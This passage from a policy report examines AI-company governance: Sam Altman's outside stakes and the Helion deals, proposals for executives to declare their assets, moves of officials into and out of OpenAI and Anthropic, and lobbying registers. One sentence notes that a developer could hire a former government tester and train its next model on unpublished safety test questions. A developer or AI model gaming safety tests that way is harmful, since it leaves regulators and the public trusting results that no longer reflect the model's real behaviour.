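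But both courts meant public power, such as making regulations or spending public money. Bank executives and newspaper owners also affect millions of people, and governments generally regulate what they do without publishing everything they own. On this view, the better response to private power is to require adequate testing, incident reports and outside inspection. *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* argues that the public must be able to challenge corporate decisions about AI. To do that, people need to know what a company decided and why, which they could not learn from a list of its executives' assets.

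The reply is convincing about private wealth in general, and it is stronger for AI developers because asset declarations would miss much of what worries people about them. A chief executive who releases an unsafe model to beat a competitor may be doing what her shareholders want, in which case no private interest conflicts with her duty to them. California blames the Hugging Face attack on a culture that put growth ahead of safety, and an executive's personal accounts aren't needed to establish that an AI company wants to grow.

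Regulating conduct works less well where a decision depends on judgement. If a safety committee approves a model that later causes harm, outsiders will struggle to show whether its members were biased or mistaken, as they do with officials. The case for disclosure is therefore strongest for people who have accepted a specific duty to put safety before profit, whatever their job title.

OpenAI's directors are in that position, because they must ignore shareholders' financial interests in safety decisions. It would be reasonable to require them to tell an attorney general, in confidence, about any shares, loans or business ties that could make this difficult. The requirement would be narrow enough to answer much of the concern in *Bonta*, and it would avoid the publicity that troubled the European courts. OpenAI could agree to it by amending the memorandum. The chief executive with a stake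 in the cooling company has a different conflict, between her own financial interests and her employer's, and she would only need to disclose the stake and stay out of the purchase.

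## Should AI executives declare their outside assets?

A small group of AI executives should declare their outside assets, mostly in confidence. The main evidence comes from OpenAI, whose chief executive, Sam Altman, has no direct shares in the company but owns large stakes in businesses that deal with it. OpenAI has a policy on such conflicts but has not published it. The fullest list of his stakes became public only because Elon Musk, who owns a competitor, took OpenAI to court.

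### Altman's investments

Altman built up a large personal portfolio while he ran Y Combinator, a firm that invests in start-ups. The Wall Street Journal's *The Opaque Investment Empire Making OpenAI’s Sam Altman Rich* valued the holdings he controlled in early 2024 at $2.8 billion or more. He estimated that he and his funds had invested in over 400 companies. He has also pledged start-up shares as collateral for a JPMorgan Chase credit line, which he uses to invest in more companies.

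OpenAI paid Sam Altman a salary of $66,000 in 2024. Because the company started as a nonprofit, he has never received direct shares in it, though he has an indirect interest through Y Combinator, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). The arrangement has one advantage for safety, since he gains little directly if OpenAI releases a model too early. But it also means most of his known wealth depends on how other companies do.

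Some of the directors who fired Sam Altman in November 2023 felt that he had disclosed too little about his start-ups for them to see how he might profit from deals he pursued for OpenAI, according to Mint's *Sam Altman’s side hustles blur the line between OpenAI’s interests*, which carries a Wall Street Journal investigation. He returned within days, and a new board then adopted a stronger conflict-of-interest policy and set up an audit committee to review conflicts involving directors and officers. Neither the details of the policy nor the committee's findings have been published, according to Los Angeles Times' *Oversight chair seeks information from OpenAI’s Sam Altman about potential financial conflicts*.

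### The Helion talks

Helion, a start-up in Washington state, is trying to build the world's first fusion power plant and has no revenue yet. Altman became its chairman in 2015 and invested $375 million in 2021. Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026), citing his testimony, reports that in late 2022 he asked OpenAI's board to explore working with Helion and vouched for the idea. The two companies signed an agreement in 2024 that gave OpenAI a chance to buy power later.

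In January 2025 Helion announced a funding round that valued it at $5.4 billion. Altman asked the Japanese investor SoftBank, which was negotiating a $40 billion investment in OpenAI, to put money into Helion, and it did. At the end of 2025 he owned about a third of Helion, a stake worth roughly $1.65 billion, according to GeekWire (2026).

By early 2026 Helion had missed a deadline for its technology and was running short of cash. Altman proposed that OpenAI invest about $500 million in Helion at a valuation of about $35 billion. Some of the OpenAI employees who considered the request doubted the technology would work. Others stayed out of the online channel for discussing the deal because they feared a court might read their messages.

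OpenAI refused to invest in Helion but signed a deal for the right to buy up to 50 gigawatts of its electricity by 2035. Helion cited that contract in talks with other investors. Altman left Helion's board in March but remained one of its largest shareholders. In June Helion raised $465 million at a valuation of $15.5 billion, as Deutscher (2026) reports in *Fusion power startup Helion valued at $15.5B in $465M funding round*.

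The refusal suggests that OpenAI's internal checks work to some extent. OpenAI had also bought no power from Helion by the time Altman testified in May, so it cannot have overpaid for any. But Helion's valuation nearly tripled in under 18 months, while it was showing investors a contract with a company that its largest backer ran. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the increase was due to the contract.

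### What Altman's recusal covered

Altman told the court that he was "recused from it on both sides" when OpenAI and Helion made their 2024 agreement, and that he did not sign it. When Musk's lawyer asked what recusal had meant in practice, Altman said it covered "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms". His recusal therefore came at the end of a process he had helped to start.

Altman was more involved in OpenAI's May 2024 content deal with Reddit, which GeekWire puts at $200 million. His Reddit shares had been worth more than $600 million when the company went public earlier that year. He took part in the negotiations but said that others were in the room and that the board would approve the final terms. He also said that the deal grew out of mediation over a legal threat, and that the board wanted him there because he knew the most about it.

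That is a sensible reason to consult him but a weaker one for letting him negotiate. By the time a board votes, the two sides have usually settled the main terms, and directors who object have to reopen the whole deal. US criminal law on officials' conflicts of interest is stricter, because it covers advice and recommendations as well as decisions. An official with Altman's stake in Helion would have needed a waiver to vouch for the company.

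Recusal also depends on whether the person who takes over has conflicts of their own. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified that his stake in OpenAI was worth nearly $30 billion and that he had put none of his own money into the company (Newsday, 2026). The American Bazaar (2026) reports that he also has stakes in two start-ups that Altman backed and a share of Altman's family fund. Altman gave him that share in 2017, when it was worth $10 million. The manager of Musk's family office warned at the time that it could give Brockman "a greater allegiance to Sam". Analytics Insight's *Elon Musk's Lawyer Questions Brockman Over Nearly $30B OpenAI Stake* adds that Brockman owned shares in the chip company Cerebras while OpenAI was discussing whether to buy it.

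A board that asks Brockman to decide in Altman's place should know about the $10 million gift. It may have made little difference to his judgement, since he has far more to lose if OpenAI does badly than he gained from the gift. But a form that covers only an executive's ties to other companies would leave out financial ties between colleagues.

Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, defended Altman in court, calling him "forthright" and "proactive and transparent" about his outside interests, according to Hindustan Times. Taylor is better placed than any outsider to know what Altman told the board. If he is right, the directors had the facts by then, but staff and future shareholders still had to trust the directors' account.

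### The verdict and the inquiries

In Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, his lawyers showed the court a list of Altman's holdings in nine companies that had done business with OpenAI. The holdings were worth more than $2 billion at the end of 2025, including $633 million in the payments company Stripe and $258 million in Retro Biosciences, which works on ageing. The trial did not settle whether Altman had handled his conflicts properly, because the jury found on 18 May 2026 that Musk had sued too late. The judge adopted the verdict and dismissed Musk's claims, as CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reports. Musk said he would appeal.

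Two official inquiries began during the trial. On 8 May the House Oversight Committee (2026) asked OpenAI for a briefing on its audit committee and for all its conflict-of-interest policies since 2015, with a deadline of 22 May. It wanted to know whether executives could use charitable money to inflate the value of companies they partly owned.

Four days later, ten Republican state attorneys general asked the markets regulator, the SEC, to examine OpenAI's filings before it sold shares to the public. They argued that state pension funds would probably be "forced buyers" of those shares, because the pensions hold funds that would have to include OpenAI. Bloomberg Law's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI’s Public Offering* (2026) reports that they wanted conflicts of interest and executives' transactions on the public record. They also saw Altman's lack of OpenAI shares as a problem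 in itself, because his finances would not suffer much if the company did. Their letter accused him of "a history of self-dealing", according to the West Virginia Attorney General's *Attorney General McCuskey, coalition of AGs urge SEC to review OpenAI*, though no court has found that.

Neither the House committee nor the SEC appears to have published any findings since. Politics may have influenced the timing. James Comer, who chairs the committee, had supported Musk's work for the Trump administration, and Musk's critics accuse him of trying to turn regulators against OpenAI. Still, the committee's main request was reasonable. A company that expects pension funds to buy its shares could publish its conflict policy without being asked.

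### A hypothetical deal, with numbers

An executive's shares in the AI developer she works for offer little protection. Suppose, for example, that she owns 10% of a supplier and no shares in the developer. The developer signs a contract with the supplier that is overpriced by $200 million, and the supplier's value rises by $1 billion. The value can rise by more than the overcharge because investors also count the normal profit on the contract and expect a famous customer to attract others.

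Her stake in the supplier rises in value by $100 million. The table shows how much of the developer she would have to own for the deal to no longer make her money.

| Her share of the developer | Gain on the supplier | Her part of the $200m loss | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $100m | $0 | $100m gain |
| 1% | $100m | $2m | $98m gain |
| 10% | $100m | $20m | $80m gain |
| 50% | $100m | $100m | Breaks even |

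Paying her in the developer's shares would do little to stop this deal, even though the attorneys general's argument might seem to favour such pay, because few executives own close to half of a large company.

Now suppose the same contract at a fair price would have raised the supplier's value by $800 million. She would have gained $80 million from that deal, and the overcharge would add only $20 million. So most of her incentive is to get the contract signed, even at a fair price. An independent check on the price would catch the overcharge, but it would not reveal that the developer should have chosen another supplier or bought nothing. To prevent such a mistake, the board has to know about her stake before anyone starts looking for suppliers.

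### What a share offering makes public

SEC rules require a company that sells shares to the US public to disclose some of its leaders' financial interests. Its prospectus must list the company's deals of more than $120,000 in which a director, an executive officer, an owner of more than 5% or a close relative of theirs has a material interest. It must also explain how the company reviews such deals, show how many of its shares the directors and top executives own, and identify which directors are independent.

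An important exception to these rules generally applies when a person's interest in a deal comes only from owning part of the other company and the developer's insiders together own less than 10% of it. The hypothetical executive's 10% stake is just large enough for the rules to cover her. If she sold a small part of it, and no other insider owned any of the supplier, the prospectus could leave out a deal that earned her almost $100 million.

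Applied to the ties at OpenAI, the rules would probably work like this:

| Tie | In the prospectus? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Power agreement with Helion | Probably | Altman owns about a third of Helion |
| Dealings with Stripe | Probably not | A $633 million stake is likely to be well under 10% of Stripe |
| Altman's proposal to invest $500 million in Helion | Probably not | OpenAI refused, so there was no deal |
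| SoftBank's investment in Helion | Probably not | OpenAI was not a party to it |
| A purchasing manager's shares in a supplier | No | The manager is not a director or executive officer |

The SoftBank case is the most worrying omission. The rule covers only deals with the developer, and this was a deal between two other companies. An executive who asks one of his company's investors to back his own start-up has an obvious conflict of interest, because he might offer the investor better terms in return. There is no evidence that Altman did so.

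OpenAI's prospectus is not public. The company filed confidentially in June 2026 and plans to sell shares in 2027 but has not set a date, according to NTV's *Gelir hedefi tutmadı. Çalışanlara yeni talimat* (2026). Under SEC rules, it must publish the prospectus at least 15 days before it starts presenting the shares to investors.

A very hostile Chinese article, 新智元's *奥特曼私人提款机曝光，OpenAI埋6650亿暗雷* (2026), relays The Information's report of leaked figures showing that 45% of OpenAI's spending in the first quarter went to related parties. That category includes Microsoft, which both invests in OpenAI and sells it computing power, so readers can infer little about Altman's personal interests from the total.

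### How far Anthropic's structure helps

Anthropic completed its share offering in November 2026. Its prospectus disclosed that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, made nearly $18 million in 2025, mostly in shares and options, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. It also disclosed that his sister Daniela chairs the board that supervises him.

The seven co-founders control 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters through Founder LLC. The other 49.9% belong to ordinary shareholders, including the founders. The founders therefore have the decisive vote on three of the seven board seats, two of which go to the Amodeis.

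The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects the other four directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes it as an independent body of five "financially disinterested" members. Its current trustees include Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US central bank. The idea is that people who do not profit from Anthropic's growth will choose directors willing to put its mission first. OpenAI's nonprofit is less separate from the company, with which it shares most of its directors.

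However, the founders can overrule the trust if they have the employees on their side, according to a close reading of the prospectus on the blog thezvi. In the blog's view, the trust looks more like a good governance body than an AI safety body.

The founders have also pledged 80% of their Anthropic shares to charity, which reduces their potential personal gain from a higher share price. The pledge does not affect their outside assets, though no portfolio on the scale of Altman's is publicly known at Anthropic.

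The trust's powers over the board do not replace a declaration either. Even careful directors appointed by disinterested trustees cannot spot a conflict with a supplier unless executives disclose their assets. The audit committee is the natural place to send the forms. Financial Express reports that all the committee's members are independent, and Nasdaq's "controlled company" exemption, which Anthropic uses for its nominating committee, does not extend to audit committees. Nasdaq also expects independent directors to review deals with insiders, so the committee would need the information anyway.

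### Three ways to declare

**A confidential declaration to the board** is the cheapest and least intrusive option. It would have given OpenAI's directors in 2023 the information they said they lacked. But directors may be reluctant to act on it. Their successors at OpenAI know that the last board to confront Altman lost most of its members within days, while he kept his job. A board can also keep the results to itself indefinitely, as OpenAI's has done.

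**A confidential declaration to an outside body** would give the same information to people the chief executive cannot replace. France's HATVP checks officials' forms against tax records, and the outside body could similarly check executives' declarations against the developer's list of suppliers, customers and companies it is in talks with. Comparing two lists is not expensive, even when an executive has 400 investments. The body would need a right, by law or contract, to see the developer's list, and it would have to keep commercial secrets.

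**Full publication** would let journalists, employees and competitors look for conflicts that others had missed. The research from India and Russia suggests that people behave differently when others can read their declarations. But most of an executive's assets have nothing to do with her job, and European courts have objected to exposing even officials' private details so widely. Full publication would also be hard to defend in the United States. Some start-ups might even use a long public list to advertise a famous backer.

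It would probably be best for executives to declare all their outside assets to the independent directors, with a copy to the outside body, and for the public to see only their stakes in companies that deal with the developer. For each stake, the developer would publish the company's name, the rough size of the holding and who made the decision in the executive's place. It could wait until a deal was signed, so that publication did not reveal negotiations.

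That would have put Altman's interests in Helion, Stripe and Reddit on record without listing his several hundred others. It also fits the evidence from Djankov and colleagues, which favours publishing sources over amounts.

### Who should file, and above what threshold?

Whether people must declare outside assets should depend on the decisions they make. The rule should cover directors, senior executives, anyone who can approve or delay a model's release, and the staff who choose major suppliers or outside testers. Trustees with power over the board should file too, since "financially disinterested" does not by itself rule out owning shares in a competitor or a chip supplier. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September 2026, so a list of 50 people would cover about 1% of them, and most researchers would have nothing to file. Independent evaluators raise different questions, because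 they judge the developer's products without working for it.

Executives should declare their partners' holdings as well as their own, though the partners' names need not be public. Altman's husband invested in the rocket company Stoke Space through what is now the couple's family office, and Altman later proposed that OpenAI buy the company or take a controlling stake. Executives should also declare debts secured on shares, because someone who has borrowed against shares in a start-up has an extra reason to keep its valuation high.

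A single threshold in dollars would work badly, because start-up valuations are unreliable and a deal with the developer can change them overnight. Altman's proposal would have made Helion worth more than six times as much on paper. His stake in Cerebras was worth only $3.2 million at the end of 2025, yet OpenAI had a $10 billion computing deal with the company. A better set of rules might be:

- **Private companies that deal or compete with the developer:** declare any stake, whatever its last valuation.
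- **Listed companies that do so:** declare holdings above $15,000, the level up to which US officials can generally ignore listed shares in a company involved in their work.
- **Other private companies:** name any stake above $50,000 in the confidential form, so that the overseer can spot a conflict if the company later becomes a supplier.
- **Homes, savings accounts and broad investment funds:** leave them out.

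A developer could reasonably choose a figure other than $50,000, but when executives declare their assets is more important. Helion became a possible supplier years after Altman first invested in it, so a form he filled in only when he joined would have been little help. Executives should update the form every year and before they suggest or join talks with a company in which they have a stake.

Some conflicts require more than a declaration. Altman testified that he spends "a huge percentage" of his time at OpenAI securing energy and computing power, and he owns about a third of an energy company. A minister in that position would normally have to sell the shares or change jobs. Boards of listed companies typically bar their top executives from taking significant stakes in outside ventures. Shares in a private start-up can be hard to sell at a fair price, so OpenAI's board could give him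 time to sell. Until then, it could put someone else in charge of buying energy and have that person report to the independent directors.

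## Should staff moves into and out of AI developers be restricted?

Governments have good reasons to limit what people do after moving between public office and an AI developer, but few reasons to ban the moves. Existing rules mostly restrict a former official's contact with government for a year or two. They rarely restrict the company that hires the official, and they do not cover moves between developers.

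### Who has moved, and on what terms

| Person | Public role | Role at the developer | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rishi Sunak | UK prime minister until July 2024 | Part-time adviser to Anthropic, October 2025 | No lobbying until July 2026 |
| Liam Booth-Smith | Sunak's chief of staff until May 2024 | External affairs at Anthropic, May 2025 | No lobbying until May 2026 |
| George Osborne | UK chancellor until 2016 | Head of OpenAI for Countries, December 2025 | None |
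| Chris Liddell | Deputy White House chief of staff in Trump's first term | Anthropic director, February 2026 | Time-limited bans had expired |
| Dean Ball | White House AI adviser; announced his exit in August 2025 | Head of Strategic Futures at OpenAI, July 2026 | Any one-year contact ban was almost over |
| Matt Clifford | Chair of ARIA, a UK research funder | Managing director of international affairs at Anthropic, September 2026 | Recusal while he held both posts |
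| Paul Christiano | Adviser at the US government's AI testing centre | Director of OpenAI's nonprofit, September 2026 | Recusal while he holds both posts |

Sunak's conditions came from ACOBA, the committee that vetted such jobs until October 2025. ACOBA's *Advice Letter* (2025) states that for two years after leaving office he should not lobby the UK government for Anthropic, advise the company on government contracts or start any contact with the government on its behalf. He also had to limit his advice to strategy, economics and geopolitics. Sunak said he would give his pay to charity.

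Booth-Smith took a full-time job that Anthropic had advertised. In its *Advice Letter* (2025), ACOBA told him not to engage with the UK government on the company's behalf or seek business through contacts he had made in other governments. He could still respond if the UK government contacted him first, for example if a minister wanted Anthropic's opinion.

Both bans ran from the day the men left office, so Sunak joined Anthropic with about nine months of his ban left, and Booth-Smith with a year. Counting from that day makes some sense, because inside information becomes outdated, and ACOBA noted that a new government had changed AI policy since they left. But their contacts among permanent officials may last longer than two years. Both bans have now expired, although parliament's separate rules against paid lobbying still apply to sitting MPs and peers.

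Osborne was chancellor from 2010 to 2016, according to Euronews' *Former UK chancellor George Osborne joins OpenAI* (2025), so the rules had stopped applying to him about seven years before he took the job. OpenAI hired him to work with governments on AI infrastructure, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Hires Ex-UK Treasury Chief Osborne for Global AI Push* (2025). Ball, a main author of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan (The Next Web, 2026), moved much sooner. He announced that he was leaving the month after the plan's release, according to FedScoop's *Lynne Parker exits White House following publication of AI plan*, and started at OpenAI eleven months after that announcement.

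### Two posts at once

Clifford tried to combine a job at Anthropic with his public post as chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which spends public money on high-risk science, much of it related to AI. The science minister, McDonald (2026), told parliament that officials learned of Clifford's plans on 31 July. In August they agreed that he could stay as chair if he stood aside from decisions that might benefit Anthropic.

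Officials had approved the arrangement in private before the job became public on 2 September. Two days later, Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, called it "a clear conflict of interest" and asked whether any conflict was too serious for recusal to resolve (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Clifford decided to resign on 6 September. *Matt Clifford quits ARIA* (Stan, 2026) notes that The Guardian reported pressure from senior MPs, while Clifford presented the decision as his own.

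McDonald let Clifford stay until 6 November to ease the handover, but on stricter terms. ARIA could not agree any partnership with Anthropic during that time and had to report to the department every fortnight on how it was using the safeguards. The ban was sensible, but it meant a public funder might lose useful projects because of its chair's other job. In the reply, McDonald did not say when a conflict would be too serious to manage through recusal.

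One reasonable test is how much of the job a person can still do after recusal. Christiano may come close to failing it. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he will recuse himself in his government role from all matters related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. The recusal needs to be that broad because a harsh assessment of a rival's model could help OpenAI. But testing models is central to the government centre's work, so it is unclear how much is left for him to advise on. He avoided this problem when he joined the government in 2024 by leaving Anthropic's oversight trust, according to Financial News' *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026).

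### What the law restricts

US criminal law mostly restricts former officials' contact with the government. Besides the bans on approaching a former agency described in the first section, a two-year ban covers contact about contracts, permits and similar cases that were pending under an official's responsibility in their last year in office, even if they did no work on them. A wilful breach is punishable by up to five years in prison.

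But former officials can generally advise their new employer behind the scenes from their first day. The permanent ban on switching sides also does not cover broad policy, so writing the AI Action Plan would not by itself stop Ball from lobbying on it.

British rules can limit advice as well as contact, as Sunak's conditions show. The *Business Appointment Rules for Ministers* cap any conditions at two years and let the Independent Adviser call a job unsuitable in exceptional cases. For civil servants, the *Business Appointment Rules for Crown Servants guidance* sets the period at one year for grade 6 and below and two years for higher grades. The government tester in the earlier example would probably fall under the one-year period.

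The British lobbying ban also has exceptions. The Civil Service Commission (2025) says in its glossary that it may allow contact with government that is integral to the new employer's normal business. That could cover a lot of contact for an AI developer that sells to departments and gives government testers access to its models.

European Union staff must tell their institution about any job, paid or unpaid, that they plan to take within two years of leaving. The institution can forbid the job or attach conditions if it is related to their recent work and could conflict with the institution's interests. The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, published guidelines on these moves in April 2026 after an inquiry into 15 EU agencies. The Brussels Times reported that only four of the agencies monitored whether former staff obeyed their restrictions, and only seven had rules for board members whose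 terms had ended. Anjinho urged agencies to set clear criteria and act quickly when someone breaches a condition, but her guidelines are not binding. The inquiry did not cover the EU's AI Office, which supervises the most capable models, because the office is part of the European Commission.

Almost all of these duties fall on the person who moves. Anthropic, however, promised ACOBA in writing that it would respect the conditions on Sunak and Booth-Smith, and said it had set up internal procedures for Sunak's role. Britain has no penalty for a company that breaks such a promise. Allott reports that the Ethics and Integrity Commission has suggested sanctions against employers, which could fill that gap.

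US procurement law already restricts some moves from government to contractors. Officials who played certain leading roles in a contract worth more than $10 million may not accept pay from the contractor for a year. A company that knowingly pays them during that year risks a civil penalty of up to $500,000 plus twice the pay. Governments could set similar limits for officials who test a developer's models or draft rules that apply to it.

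### From a developer into government

People who move from a developer into government may still hold shares in it. In the US, they generally have to recuse themselves or get a waiver, even if the shares have not yet vested. Selling the shares removes most of the conflict of interest. The government can let officials defer capital gains tax on a required sale if they reinvest in government bonds or diversified funds.

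Shares in a private company are harder to sell because staff often have to wait for a sale that the company organises. Anthropic's share offering in November 2026 should make selling easier for its staff once any lock-up period ends. OpenAI's shares are not yet listed.

Selling shares does not remove loyalty to a former employer. US ethics rules therefore generally keep new officials out of matters involving that employer for a year, unless their agency decides otherwise. The period is two years if the employer made them a special payment of more than $10,000 after learning they might join the government. The two-year period could apply if a developer let a departing researcher keep shares she would normally forfeit.

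In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and then Anthropic, became director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre. He had apparently given up his shares, but the White House still forced him out on his fourth day, according to a Washington Post report quoted in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026). The Post's anonymous sources said officials were concerned about his work for Anthropic, and that some senior White House figures had not known about the appointment in advance.

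Anthropic was then in a dispute with the administration. It had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and the defence secretary had declared the company a risk to the supply chain. In *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, Mitchell (2026) reports that the Commerce Department, which runs the testing centre, said only that it had decided to move in a different direction. Sources told her that Burns was still completing the hiring process.

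The Post's explanation is more convincing, because the department offered no other reason. Ball, who had not yet joined OpenAI, also blamed the Anthropic connection and said that Burns had given up valuable shares and moved across the country for the job. No official publicly cited the legitimate concern about the appointment, which was that the director of a testing centre might have had to stay out of Anthropic's tests for a year. The White House seems to have objected to Burns's past work at Anthropic, which he could not remedy by selling his shares.

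His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after three months. A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the appointment was always meant to be temporary, but the department had not mentioned this when it announced Fall as the next director in April. In November the centre, by then renamed, still had no permanent leader, and its staff were informally reporting to a White House office, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. A centre that cannot compete on pay needs candidates to believe that they will at least have the job if they give up their shares.

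### Why moves between developers are hard to restrict

California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, voids nearly all non-compete clauses, which bar employees from joining a rival. Since 2024 it has also been unlawful for employers to try to enforce one, even if the employee signed it in another state. The main exception is for people who sell a business, so a founder who sells a start-up to an AI developer could still be bound. English courts, by contrast, will enforce a non-compete that goes no further than necessary to protect a legitimate interest.

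California protects trade secrets, so an engineer who leaves may not take a model's code or confidential training methods to a competitor. But California courts will not block her new job merely because she will remember some of what she learned.

Developers cannot avoid this by agreeing not to hire each other's staff. In 2010 the US Department of Justice sued six technology companies, including Apple and Google, under antitrust law for agreeing not to approach one another's employees. Four of the companies later paid $415 million to settle a lawsuit by workers.

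A safety motive would probably not make such an agreement legal. In 1978 a society of engineers argued before the Supreme Court that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous buildings. The court refused to consider whether competition itself was harmful. An industry body that made safety researchers wait six months before joining a rival would therefore take a serious legal risk, unless a law required the delay.

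There is also less need for a restriction here, because an engineer who changes companies usually has no public duty that the move could compromise. The case for a restriction is stronger when someone moves from overseeing a developer to working for it. In August 2026, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left the trust that elects most of Anthropic's board and became the company's chief global affairs officer. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuellar as first global affairs chief*, he had been a trustee since January and now reports to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

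Nothing suggests that the prospect of a job affected Cuéllar's decisions as a trustee. But a trustee who hopes to become an executive has a reason to please the current ones. Anthropic could adopt a policy of not hiring trustees for a year after they leave, which would leave them free to work elsewhere.

### How developers hold on to staff

Even without a non-compete, unvested shares can make leaving expensive. Suppose an engineer receives shares worth $4 million that vest evenly over four years, and she leaves after one year. If the price has not changed, she keeps $1 million and forfeits $3 million. Another developer can make up the loss with its own shares but a government cannot, so unvested shares are a bigger obstacle to joining a government testing centre than to joining a competitor.

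Some exit terms have also restricted what former staff could say. Until 2024 OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing their vested shares. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that year, refused to sign. When the terms became public, Sam Altman apologised, and OpenAI said it had never taken back vested shares. It then released most former staff from the promise.

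Non-disparagement agreements weaken every other rule in this area, because former employees are among the few people who could reveal that an executive hid a conflict or that a developer rewarded a friendly official. US securities rules bar companies from preventing people from reporting possible violations to the SEC. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on advanced AI, also protects certain whistleblowers. These protections are clearest for people who go to the authorities, and a former employee who talks to a journalist may still be at risk. Developers should drop non-disparagement terms that cover safety or conflicts of interest, and should never make vested shares depend on silence.

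### What each side gains

The least controversial benefit of staff movement is expertise. Few people know how to test the most capable models, and many who do have worked for a developer. A government that refused to hire anyone from the industry would have to rely more on what companies told it. Developers also need people who understand how governments work. City AM's *Why Westminster's finest keep ending up on Big Tech's payroll* argues that companies hire former officials partly for their access, but also because they know how ministers and civil servants make policy while the rules are still being written.

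Critics think companies hire former officials mainly to gain influence. The Labour MP Alex Sobel told The National that technology companies may be hiring senior figures from past governments to "water down much-needed regulation" (Bicer, 2026). The Revolving Door Project, a US campaign group, has counted 98 former senior Biden administration officials who went to companies in the AI industry, including Amazon and Meta. The group's *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (Dardari, 2026) describes such hiring as a way for the industry to get weak regulation and lucrative contracts.

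The count shows that these moves are common, but not that they changed any decision. The group also accepts that the Trump administration may have pushed some of these people out of government jobs they wanted to keep. Hiring former officials does not reliably win goodwill. Less than two weeks after Ball started at OpenAI, a senior Pentagon official attacked his views on regulation, as Axios' *Top Pentagon official blasts OpenAI's Dean Ball* (2026) reports. Liddell was on Anthropic's board when the administration temporarily stopped the company from selling its best models to foreigners. Still, both companies might have fared worse without these hires.

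A more serious risk is that officials will do favours for a future employer before they leave, given the evidence that patent examiners were lenient towards firms that later hired them. Government testers may also know the questions in unpublished safety tests, and a developer that hired one could train its next model to pass them. They may also have seen a competitor's unreleased model. A former tester could share either kind of knowledge with a new employer without contacting his old office.

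### Choosing between the limits

| Limit | Best suited to | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Contact ban | Former ministers and senior officials | Advice given inside the company |
| Job ban | Testers who know secret tests or competitors' plans | Favours done before leaving |
| Forced sale of shares | Developers' staff who enter government | Loyalty and hopes of returning |
| Public notice | Senior moves in either direction | Breaches that nobody follows up |

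**A contact ban** should be the standard limit for people leaving senior public posts, because it targets the access that lobbying clients seem to pay for and still lets people work. It should cover replies as well as approaches, except for meetings that the government requests and publishes. The former minister in the earlier example, who coaches a developer's staff for a monthly fee, would also need a limit on the advice she gives, like the one placed on Sunak. Outsiders would struggle to check what she said in private, so the company should have to confirm every year that she had followed the conditions, and be fined if it made a false statement.

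**A job ban** is much harsher and should be rare. Britain expects permanent secretaries, the civil servants who run departments, to wait three months before taking an outside job, according to the Institute for Government. An agency could bar a tester who has seen its secret tests from joining a developer until it has replaced them, which might take a few months. The government should pay him while he waits, since the wait is for its benefit. It should also take him off a developer's tests as soon as he starts discussing a job there.

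Senior government officials whose posts affect AI companies should have to sell their shares in those companies, provided that they get time to sell and can defer the tax. Junior staff whose work rarely affects their former employer could keep their shares and recuse themselves when it does. A sale does little to remove the conflict of interest of an official who expects to return to the company, so officials should also list any promise of a future job on their declaration.

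**Public notice** takes little effort, and the Clifford case suggests that it can work quickly. MPs challenged his arrangement within two days of learning about his new job, which officials had known about for a month. ACOBA published its letters too late for that kind of challenge, at a point when withdrawing would embarrass everyone. Governments would do better to publish the conditions on a senior person's new job, along with the employer's written promise to respect them, at least two weeks before the person starts.

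## What should a lobbying register show about AI developers?

A lobbying register should show which officials an AI developer contacted, what it wanted from them and which outsiders it paid to make its case. Such a register needs less adapting than the other two main tools because lobbying registers already cover private companies. But existing registers have large gaps. Lobbyists in the United States do not have to name the officials they contact, and in Britain a developer's own staff do not have to register.

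### What triggers registration

In the United States, the Lobbying Disclosure Act treats an employee as a lobbyist if she makes more than one lobbying contact and spends at least 20% of her time at the company on lobbying over a three-month period. Lobbying contacts include messages to members of Congress, their aides and senior executive officials about laws, policies or contracts. A company with such an employee must register once its lobbying costs exceed $16,000 in a quarter. An outside firm must register for any client that pays it more than $3,500.

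Every quarter, US companies with in-house lobbyists and lobbying firms report how much they spent on or earned from lobbying, the bills and issues they lobbied on, the lobbyists' names, and the chambers and agencies they contacted. A reader can learn that OpenAI lobbied the Commerce Department, but not whom it met there, when or how often.

The European Union's Transparency Register has no minimum for the time or money spent on lobbying. It is based on an agreement between the Parliament, the Council and the Commission, which make registration a condition of access, so an unregistered company cannot meet a commissioner. Companies report the EU laws they have tried to influence, the number of people involved and a range for their annual costs. The register also covers indirect methods, such as position papers and commissioned research. The main penalty is removal from the register, and there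 are no fines.

Britain's lobbying law covers only consultant lobbyists. According to the Office of the Registrar of Consultant Lobbyists' *Summary of investigation*, it applies to people or companies registered for VAT, a sales tax, that communicate with a minister or permanent secretary on behalf of a paying client. They report their clients' names each quarter, but not which official they contacted or what they discussed.

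### How much AI companies lobby

In *Generative Influence*, written for the US advocacy group Public Citizen, Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) searched federal lobbying reports from 2020 to 2025 for mentions of AI, data centres, autonomous vehicles and related terms. They found that 3,570 people, or 26% of all federal lobbyists, had lobbied on these issues at least once in 2025, up from 1,332, or 11%, in 2022.

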